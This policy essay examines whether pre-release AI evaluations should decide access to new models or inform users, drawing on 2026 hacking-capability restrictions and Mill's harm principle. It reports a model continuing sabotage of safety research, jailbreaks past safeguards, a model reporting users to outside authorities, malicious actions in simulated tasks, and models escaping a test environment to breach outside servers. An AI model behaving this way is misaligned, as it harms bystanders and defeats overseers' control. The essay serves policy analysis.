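# Should pre-release AI evaluations decide who gets access, or inform those who choose?

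## What do pre-release evaluations report, and how can the results be used?

A pre-release evaluation is a test of an AI model run before the model becomes generally available. The company that trains the model, its developer, runs most of these tests and usually lets a few outside organisations run some. The results matter to many people because one large language model may write code for a bank, summarise notes for a hospital and answer a teenager's questions, and because some of the abilities that make it useful can also be used to cause harm. People disagree about how the results should be used. A developer or a government can use them to decide who may have the model, or it can share the results with the people and organisations considering the model and let them decide whether to use it.

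### What the tests measure

Evaluators test what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls these tests dangerous capability assessments, propensity assessments and safeguard testing.

Capability tests are meant to find the most a model can do, so evaluators often run them with refusals and filters switched off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that the company released in June, describes a typical example. Staff gave Mythos 5 a collection of crashes that an older model had found in the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it should not (here, copy a secret). Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts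 (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's strongest generally available model.

Developers need more than a score to judge how dangerous a model is. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three ways to make that judgement. The developer can compare the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. It can test the model for a skill that experts regard as the bottleneck in an attack, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon. Or it can have people act out a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model helps.

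Some evaluations test how a model behaves rather than what it can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Mythos 5 in the role of a research agent inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. The model committed none on its own initiative. AISI then started it partway through a record in which the sabotage had already begun, and it continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview and 1% for two other Claude models. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, since the model had not taken the opening steps itself. That is a reasonable point, but a firm planning to let the model do research unsupervised would still want to know that the rate was seven times that of Mythos Preview.

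Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer puts around a model, and a jailbreak is a way past them. AISI's specialists attacked the safeguards on Fable 5, the version meant for everyone. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. A public contest, with roughly 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on an older model, produced two successful jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. The two results are mostly consistent, because the contest counted only completed tasks and gave participants no means of automating their attacks, whereas AISI also reported partial successes.

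### Who runs the tests, and with what access

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the September successors, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house and that input from outside evaluators contributed to its launch decision.

Some of those outsiders are governments. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and its mandate has centred on national security since 2025. Among private groups, METR measures how much substantial work a model can do on its own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*,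 though developers give it model access and tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs for outside evaluators: checking the developer's own tests, trying different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum insists that outside tests complement internal ones rather than replace them. As an industry body, it has an interest in that position, but the position is also realistic, because few outside organisations can yet do this testing and the developer knows its own system best.

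Access for testing differs from access for use. Hurel and colleagues grade an evaluator's access in three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads replies, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word of output, or permission to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything, including the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the training data. Deeper access allows more rigorous testing but increases the risk of theft. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but nobody has settled how much that is.

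An evaluator may receive a version of a model that customers cannot get. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a copy without the usual guardrails, along with the model's raw reasoning text. By contrast, Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the public could soon use Fable 5.1, which runs on identical weights. A reason to keep a model from the public is, if anything, a reason to let testers examine it, since outsiders cannot otherwise check whether the restriction is justified.

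### From handover to system card

Anthropic asked METR to judge whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research, one of the dangers listed in Anthropic's safety policy. It gave METR access to a pre-release snapshot of the model through an API, which lets programs send requests to the model, plus a small amount of additional evidence. METR ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, but it occasionally misread detailed instructions, and on a more open-ended research problem it chose poor measures of success.

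METR could not find the upper limit of the model's ability with these tasks. It concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks, and that a more confident judgement would need more time, tests and information from the developer. Anthropic used these findings in its own risk assessment, decided that the model fell short of its threshold for automated research, and released the model on June 9.

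Anthropic then published an excerpt from METR's report in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards. It added that it read the findings as consistent with its own determination. The executive summary mentions only this agreement, in one sentence. METR's admission that its tasks could not bound the model's ability appears nearly fifty pages later, in a document of more than 300 pages, and most readers will never get that far.

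Pre-release testing is quick. According to the dates miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and had preliminary results on August 1, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research's whole testing period was three days. Contracts also limit evaluators. METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although it reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

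A system card covers much more than a model's dangers. Anthropic's June card has chapters on weapons and hacking, mental health conversations, the model's honesty, its possible welfare, and its benchmark scores. The developer writes the whole card and continues to revise it. Anthropic amended the card twice in the 16 days after release, once because it had changed some of the safeguards and once to correct a risk rating in the summary from "low" to "very low". Anyone who relies on a card should check its date and which version of the model each test used.

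### Five uses of one finding

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports tests showing that the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. In outside tests, the model also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

The most drastic response is to stop the release. Outsiders cannot misuse the model unless they steal it, but they also cannot use it to find and fix flaws. A stop can be short and internal. For example, Anthropic did not let its staff use Mythos Preview widely until it had spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour.

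Restricting the model to certain users keeps some of the benefit. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to partners that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work. The partners get a head start on attackers. A small firm that has the same flaws in its code but wasn't invited gets no direct benefit, though it gains if a partner repairs software it also uses.

A third option is to release the model widely but require safeguards, as with Fable 5. A filter scans the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious traffic to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. In the ordinary app, blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. On one benchmark of exploit writing, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Fable 5.1 still block some harmless requests.

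The remaining two uses leave the choice with others. A deployer is an organisation that puts a model to use, and the hacking finding concerns it both as a possible customer and as a possible target. AISI's results are more useful to it than a benchmark score. Mythos 5 broke all the way through a weakly defended simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. No model that AISI had tested could finish a similar network with antivirus software on every machine, outdated protocols disabled and signed traffic, although the best got to step 21 of 23. An IT manager can act on that: basic precautions still help, but the margin is thin. (AISI's networks had no human defenders, so a firm with people on watch may do better.)

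Users, the people who work or talk with the system, can do less with the finding. Most need only install updates promptly. Those who do security work should know that Fable 5 may pass their request to another model, and the app notifies them when it does. Informing users has a weakness because some may be attackers, who could learn from the warning that the system would be useful to them.

A developer can combine these uses. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to trusted partners, put filters on Fable 5 and published the results for everyone. Developers announce thresholds in advance, levels of measured ability at which a safeguard or restriction applies, but someone still has to judge what a result calls for. Anthropic notes that its scaling policy did not oblige it to withhold Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 fell into the lower of the company's two tiers of hacking risk, and Anthropic added extra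 filters anyway. GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, and OpenAI released it broadly with stronger protections.

### Who needs to know what

The developer needs full transcripts and the exact wording of each successful jailbreak to fix the vulnerabilities. Publishing that much detail would help attackers.

Deployers need to know how a model fails in work like theirs and what they can do about it. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra took malicious actions, such as planting harmful code in other people's projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out that access. A software firm can learn from this that it should state any ban on internet access explicitly, and that instructions alone will not be enough. A bank might care more about Anthropic's warning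 against giving its June model powerful tools together with material that looks like evidence of serious wrongdoing, because in rare cases the model has reported its suspicions to outside authorities.

A short notice at the moment of use helps users more than a chapter of evaluation results. For example, when answering factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A student or journalist who knows this can check its answers.

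A bystander is someone who may be harmed by a system without having chosen to use it. For example, a hospital patient's records may be lost to an attacker using a model that neither the patient nor the hospital has ever used. Reading the system card beforehand would not have helped the patient, who had no decision to make about the model. The patient needed someone else to act on the evaluation's finding, and now needs prompt notice of the breach and a way to learn who was responsible.

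### The two positions

Those who want evaluations to decide access begin with the case of that patient. They argue that when a model can break into computers, many of the people at risk have not agreed to that risk, and warning the user does not protect them. Publishing the finding and letting everyone choose in effect leaves the decision to the least scrupulous user. The few specialists who see the results first may be the only people able to act in time. If a limit turns out to be too strict, the developer can lift it, but it cannot take back stolen records.

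Those who want evaluations to inform people's choices reply that testers examine a snapshot of a model for a few days or weeks in artificial conditions, and cannot know what a particular hospital or person needs it for or would lose without it. The same skills can be used to break or repair software, so limiting access leaves some people's systems undefended, and a small group decides whose. Adults already choose surgery and investments after learning the risks. Anyone with evidence of a danger, they argue, should share it with the people who would bear it, and should have to show that telling them is not enough before deciding on their behalf.

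## How did evaluation results decide who could use new models in 2026?

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government limited access to four new models because of concern about hacking. Test results explain that concern much better than they explain who received each model and how long everyone else waited, because from June onwards officials and companies decided this in private and published no criteria.

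| Model | Who limited access | Who could use it meanwhile | How the limit ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, in April | Partners in Project Glasswing | It stayed closed to the public; Anthropic released successors in June |
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department, June 12 | Nobody | The department lifted its controls on June 30, and public access returned on July 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic at launch on June 9, then the Commerce Department on June 12 | Nobody until June 26, then over 100 US organisations | The department lifted its controls on June 30, but the model stayed with selected organisations |
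| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request, June 26 | About 20 customers | OpenAI released it to the public on July 9 |

### Anthropic chooses its partners

Anthropic imposed the first limit, though no agency required it to. Because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results, the company offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, its group of partners that maintain important software.

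Anthropic probably considered more than security when choosing members. Anthropic and OpenAI, which runs a similar programme called Daybreak, have often included major enterprise customers, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A large customer may well run software that millions of people depend on, so the commercial and security reasons for including it overlap. Still, a small software maker that Anthropic left out could not appeal to any outside body.

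Even so, this decision followed from evaluation results more directly than any later one. Anthropic ran the tests, decided to limit access, and published both the results and the decision, so outsiders could judge whether the limit was justified. In June it switched to offering Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to everyone.

The April results also caused alarm in Washington. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to the capital and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought Amodei had frightened people but conceded that the warning had some truth in it, according to O'Brien's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

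### A voluntary order with a classified threshold

On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for the Trump administration, which had favoured fast development with few rules. A draft executive order would have given agencies 90 days to test new models, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported. Trump postponed the order on May 21, hours before its planned announcement, and on June 2 signed a version with a much shorter review period.

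The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, organisations that get a model before, or instead of, the general public. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

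Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, although several news reports described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate, but most customers have no way to check why a model qualified or didn't.

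The order also addresses one of the main objections to limiting access, that it leaves small organisations undefended. The Department of Homeland Security must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It is unclear how many have received a covered model, because the government keeps the list of partners secret.

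Two clauses limit the order's legal force. One states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The other states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that disputes the NSA's decision, or a company missing from the list of partners, cannot sue under the order. The order also provides no appeal process of its own.

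According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the administration had little choice but to say it was not creating a licensing system, because doing so lawfully would have required either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. Ten days after the order was signed, however, the Commerce Department used a different power to take a model away from its users.

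### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. In the weeks before, testers from the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, which would get the model to help with a wide range of hacking tasks. AISI had found a narrower jailbreak, and Anthropic acknowledged at launch that perfect resistance was probably not achievable.

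Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, then found another way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon shared its report with the administration, raising concern there about China's access to the technology, according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls. The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed when it later sued for the government's records. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real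 time, so it cut off access for everyone.

According to the complaint, no agency had ever used this export-control authority to limit access to an AI model. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, from the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, argues that the authority was a poor fit. Export controls normally target a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, but this directive cut off a whole class of people from a service regardless of how they used it.

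The government never published its evidence, and its letter to Anthropic gave no specifics. Officials spoke in general terms of hostile actors getting past the safeguards. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, claimed that the administration had used its export powers only "after begging them for hours to work with us". According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If both accounts are right, the government asked first and compelled the company when it refused.

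Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. It ran other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and published the results only after the restriction, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

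Outside specialists agreed with Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also posed. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could release almost nothing, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps.

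These comparisons are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, though they do not rule out that the same method could do more. AISI's testers had sometimes got Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, so officials had some reason to want a pause while they investigated. But Anthropic was already reporting on the evening of the directive that GPT-5.5 could match the result, so a pause of a few days would have been much easier to defend than one of nineteen days.

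Some critics suspected another motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

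That ruling concerned a different department and a different measure, so it does not show why the Commerce Department acted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* harshly criticizes the administration but acknowledges that the export controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. Without a published finding, outsiders cannot tell whether the department acted on a real security concern or a grudge.

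### What changed before Fable 5 returned

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, which had far stronger safeguards, stayed offline for five more days. Restoring the version with weaker safeguards first would make sense if officials cared mainly about who could reach the underlying model, since the government could vet those organisations but not the general public.

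The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The filter blocks it in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which the filters blocked as a precaution. If so, the fix made little difference to safety. Anthropic also said that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the government's own specialists gave little support to the case for a recall.

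Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It offered staff and computing power for joint research. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations, which left the foreign partners in Project Glasswing waiting for access.

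I doubt the new filter alone explains the return, since the government secured promises of much more than a fix for one jailbreak. This is an inference, because the two sides negotiated privately. The Atlantic Council points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In this case, it gave other developers no guidance on what would trigger or end a suspension.

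One useful proposal came out of the episode. In June the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so "someone got past the safeguards" could describe almost anything. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different attacks it works for
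- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

Amazon's technique would score very low on the first of these, because Haiku 4.5 could match the exploit. The companies drafting the scale would benefit from lenient scoring, so someone else should check the scores. But even a rough scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about on June 12.

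### A limited preview for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on June 26, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, it released the model to a small group of partners instead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the change to a government request. The company had told officials about its plans and the model's abilities before the launch.

OpenAI's own test results did not require a phased release. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested, so it fell below the threshold for Critical hacking risk in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI cautioned that a benchmark cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for phasing the release.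 This is a fair point about benchmarks, although the company had been ready to launch openly before the government intervened.

About 20 customers got access. OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were participating, while O'Brien reported that the administration had to approve them. If O'Brien is right, officials were already choosing individual customers, with no statute or published rule on how to do it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the arrangement had no law, process, or oversight.

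Quartz reported that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the officials involved were Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and the company resolved them. The administration approved a broad release, and OpenAI opened the model to the public on July 9.

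This intervention looks the most like an evaluation deciding access of any the government made. A specialist agency tested the model before its wide release, the developer dealt with the concerns, and the limit ended in under two weeks. But we do not know what CAISI found, what OpenAI changed or what standard the model met. In June, officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. The testing may have been excellent, but hospitals and software firms deciding whether to use the model learned nothing from it.

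The company had no formal way to appeal, but it could have refused the request, since the executive order didn't compel it to agree. The Center for American Progress argues that Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat and made such agreements voluntary in name only. This seems right to me, at least for June, because a company that has just watched its main rival lose two products within ninety minutes will not treat a request from the same government as optional.

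OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying it did not want this process to become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people defending computer networks. On the same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew. According to the essay, even the administration did not seem to know what precautions would make it comfortable with a broad release.

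### Gold Eagle and the clearing of partners

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. Its basic job is uncontroversial. It checks the flaws that organisations find with powerful models, prevents duplicated work and decides which patches are most urgent. Information sharing depends on liability protections in a 2015 law, which at the time of the launch were due to lapse on September 30. A senior official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

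Three days after the launch, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cited an anonymous source who said the clearinghouse would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. Developers would need explicit approval for their partners, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. This would go well beyond the order, which covers the clearinghouse and the choice of partners in separate sections and describes that choice as a collaboration.

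A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Records that emerged in the autumn make this denial look incomplete. According to the government's index, they include 28 messages to AI developers, nearly all emails, that name the trusted partners "cleared" for pre-release access to a covered model. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, reported the index's description in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which covers documents in the Protect Democracy case.

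The official's statement may be literally true, because clearing partners for early access is different from approving a public release. But during the weeks when only partners have a model, a company that wants it needs the government's clearance.

According to the index, the government drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted, which suggests that developers propose customers and officials clear them. The earliest message is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview and the return of Mythos 5, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework meant to govern the practice.

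### A framework only the companies have seen

That framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through it on August 4 with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by secret and voluntary rules.

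The executive order outlines what the framework should cover, including confidentiality and protection against theft by insiders. Nobody outside the process can see how officials filled in that outline, such as which evidence they weigh when clearing a partner or whether a developer can contest a decision. The secrecy also favours companies already inside the process, because a newcomer cannot prepare for a review whose terms only its larger competitors have read. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

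The order classifies the threshold, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Attackers could learn from a published hacking benchmark which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. These risks do not explain why the procedure for choosing partners should be secret too.

Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for granting access, but deliberately did not request the classified benchmark. In its complaint, the group contrasts the government's silence with the response to a July security incident in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks,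 OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis. The group argues that those evaluators cannot know whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure.

The government answered on October 30 that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and could not release any part of them. It warned of "grave damage to national security". But in August, an unnamed White House official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, while saying that this did not oblige the White House to broadcast it. The seven pages may mention classified details of the benchmark, but that would hardly justify withholding every line.

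The government pointed to only one record on the legal basis for the framework and Gold Eagle, a May 24 draft of the executive order. The index lists nothing described as terms for taking part in Gold Eagle. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would write a power to restrict models into law.

### Allied testers and the models since September

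The order also left allied governments unsure of their position. In May, while the White House was still drafting it, one question was whether a developer that gave the US government a model early could also let allied countries test it (Axios, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed sharing models with foreign governments as unresolved in October.

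AISI has supplied some of the most useful public evidence about these models, yet it did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release. Only the framework's participants can know whether it restricts sharing models before release. If it does, it is reducing the number of capable people doing the evaluations on which access is meant to be based.

The latest of the 28 clearance messages is dated September 17, so officials were still vetting partners more than two months after OpenAI's limited preview ended. The index cannot show whether the vetting stopped on that date, because Protect Democracy and the government had agreed on the scope of the search only two days earlier. Anthropic kept its two-part arrangement for the September models, offering Fable 5.1 to the public.

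OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show how loosely test results and access can be connected. Sol fell below the company's Critical threshold for hacking, but was available only to about 20 customers for thirteen days. Astra, the next major model, crossed that threshold, and OpenAI released it broadly. Astra's stronger protections may justify the difference, since the threshold measures only ability. But a bank planning to use either model could not have predicted from the test results which one it would have to wait for.

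## Which risks can be left to the user's choice?

Whether an evaluation should limit access depends partly on who would be harmed. The US restrictions of 2026 all concerned hacking, whose victims rarely have any say over which model an attacker uses. Many other AI risks fall on the user, who can read a warning and decide whether to accept them.

### Who bears the harm

Some harms fall mainly on the person using the model. A man may follow a chatbot's bad advice about a rash, or come to depend on it for company and stop seeing his friends. He can get a second opinion, use the chatbot less, or decide that the benefits are worth the risk.

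Other harms fall on the people a deployer serves. A patient may get the wrong dose because the hospital's model misread a note, and a job applicant may miss an interview because an employer's model ranked her badly. The hospital and the employer chose the models. The patient may be able to ask a doctor to check, but the applicant may not know a model was involved. Telling deployers about a model's errors protects these people only as far as the deployer cares about them or fears they will sue.

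Keeping the model from everyone would be a crude way to protect the job applicant, because the harm depends on how the deployer uses the model. The same model may be adequate for drafting the employer's letters. A rule about hiring decisions, or a right to have a person review them, would protect the applicant more directly.

Bystanders bear most of the harm from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (an AI system acting against the wishes of the people running it). Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI models broke into its servers in July. Limiting customers' access would not have prevented that, because OpenAI had not yet released the models.

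Risks to the user and risks to others overlap. For example, a parent who depends on a chatbot may neglect a child. But almost every private choice affects somebody else a little, so a rule that counted every indirect effect would leave almost nothing to the user's choice.

### Mill's harm principle

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others". A person's own good is a reason to advise him, argue with him or plead with him, but not to force him. On this view, the man with the rash should get a warning about the chatbot and then decide for himself, but society may stop someone from using a model to attack a hospital.

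Harm to others can justify interference but does not always do so. Anyone who wins a job or a competitive examination disappoints the losers, and the final chapter of *On Liberty* accepts this unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. By that standard, a translator who loses work to a firm with a better model is harmed, but that harm would not justify withholding the model.

Mill's discussion of poisons comes closest to the problem of a model that can both attack and repair software. He wrote that it would be right to ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but that a ban would also affect people who need it for useful purposes. He approved of a warning label, since no buyer could want to be unaware that the product is poisonous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would always make poison more expensive for honest buyers and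 sometimes impossible to get. He suggested instead that the seller record the buyer's name, address and stated purpose, so that a poisoner would find it hard to escape detection.

A system card is like Mill's label, government clearance of trusted partners is like his certificate, and a developer's identity checks and logs are like his register. His preference for labels and registers over certificates makes sense for most models. But a register deters only people who fear getting caught. A hacker working for a foreign state may not, and no prosecution can undo the release of a pathogen. Open-weight models have no register, because each copy runs on its owner's machine.

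### What the user's calculation leaves out

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. LawAI, a legal research institute, applies the idea to developers, who do not bear the risk that a terrorist will use their system to help build a biological weapon. The same reasoning applies to users.

Suppose a user weighs the benefit of a model against the harm she expects to suffer herself. The benefit is worth 10 to her and she expects harm of 5, but the actual harm would be 20. Without a warning, she uses the model and ends up 10 worse off. If she reads an accurate warning and believes it, she doesn't use it.

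A ban would save her the same 10, but it would stop another user who gets a benefit of 30 from the model and would sensibly accept the harm of 20. Disclosure lets them choose differently.

Now suppose that the benefit is 100, the user's own harm is 20 and the harm to bystanders is 150. The user gains 80 and goes ahead, although the overall result is a loss of 70. Disclosing her own risk changes nothing, even if she had previously underestimated it, because the benefit is still much larger. (These figures are best read as totals across all users, since most people cause no harm and a few may cause a great deal.)

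Telling users about the harm to bystanders might help a little, because many people care about strangers. In this example, though, a user would have to give strangers' losses more than half the weight of her own before she stopped. The people most likely to stop are the conscientious ones, who were probably the least dangerous already, while an attacker may count the victim's loss as a benefit.

### When another model could do the same harm

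Restricting the model in the second example would prevent 150 of harm, and users would lose 80, for a net gain of 70. But this assumes that nobody can get the same help elsewhere. The relevant measure is the model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. If 80% of the bystander harm would occur anyway through another model, the restriction prevents only 30, while users still lose 80. With these numbers, the restriction stops being worthwhile once about 47% of the harm would happen anyway.

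The answer changes again if honest users can also switch to another model, or if some of them keep their access:

| Who can get similar help despite the restriction | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 150 | 80 | +70 |
| Attackers, for 80% of the harm | 30 | 80 | −50 |
| Attackers, for 80% of the harm, and honest users, for 80% of their benefit | 30 | 16 | +14 |
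| Attackers, for 80% of the harm, while trusted partners keep three-quarters of the benefit | 30 | 20 | +10 |

Attackers' ability to switch to another model defeats the case for a restriction only if they can switch much more easily than honest users. This is plausible for hacking, because a criminal can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, while a hospital or bank may have rules against using it.

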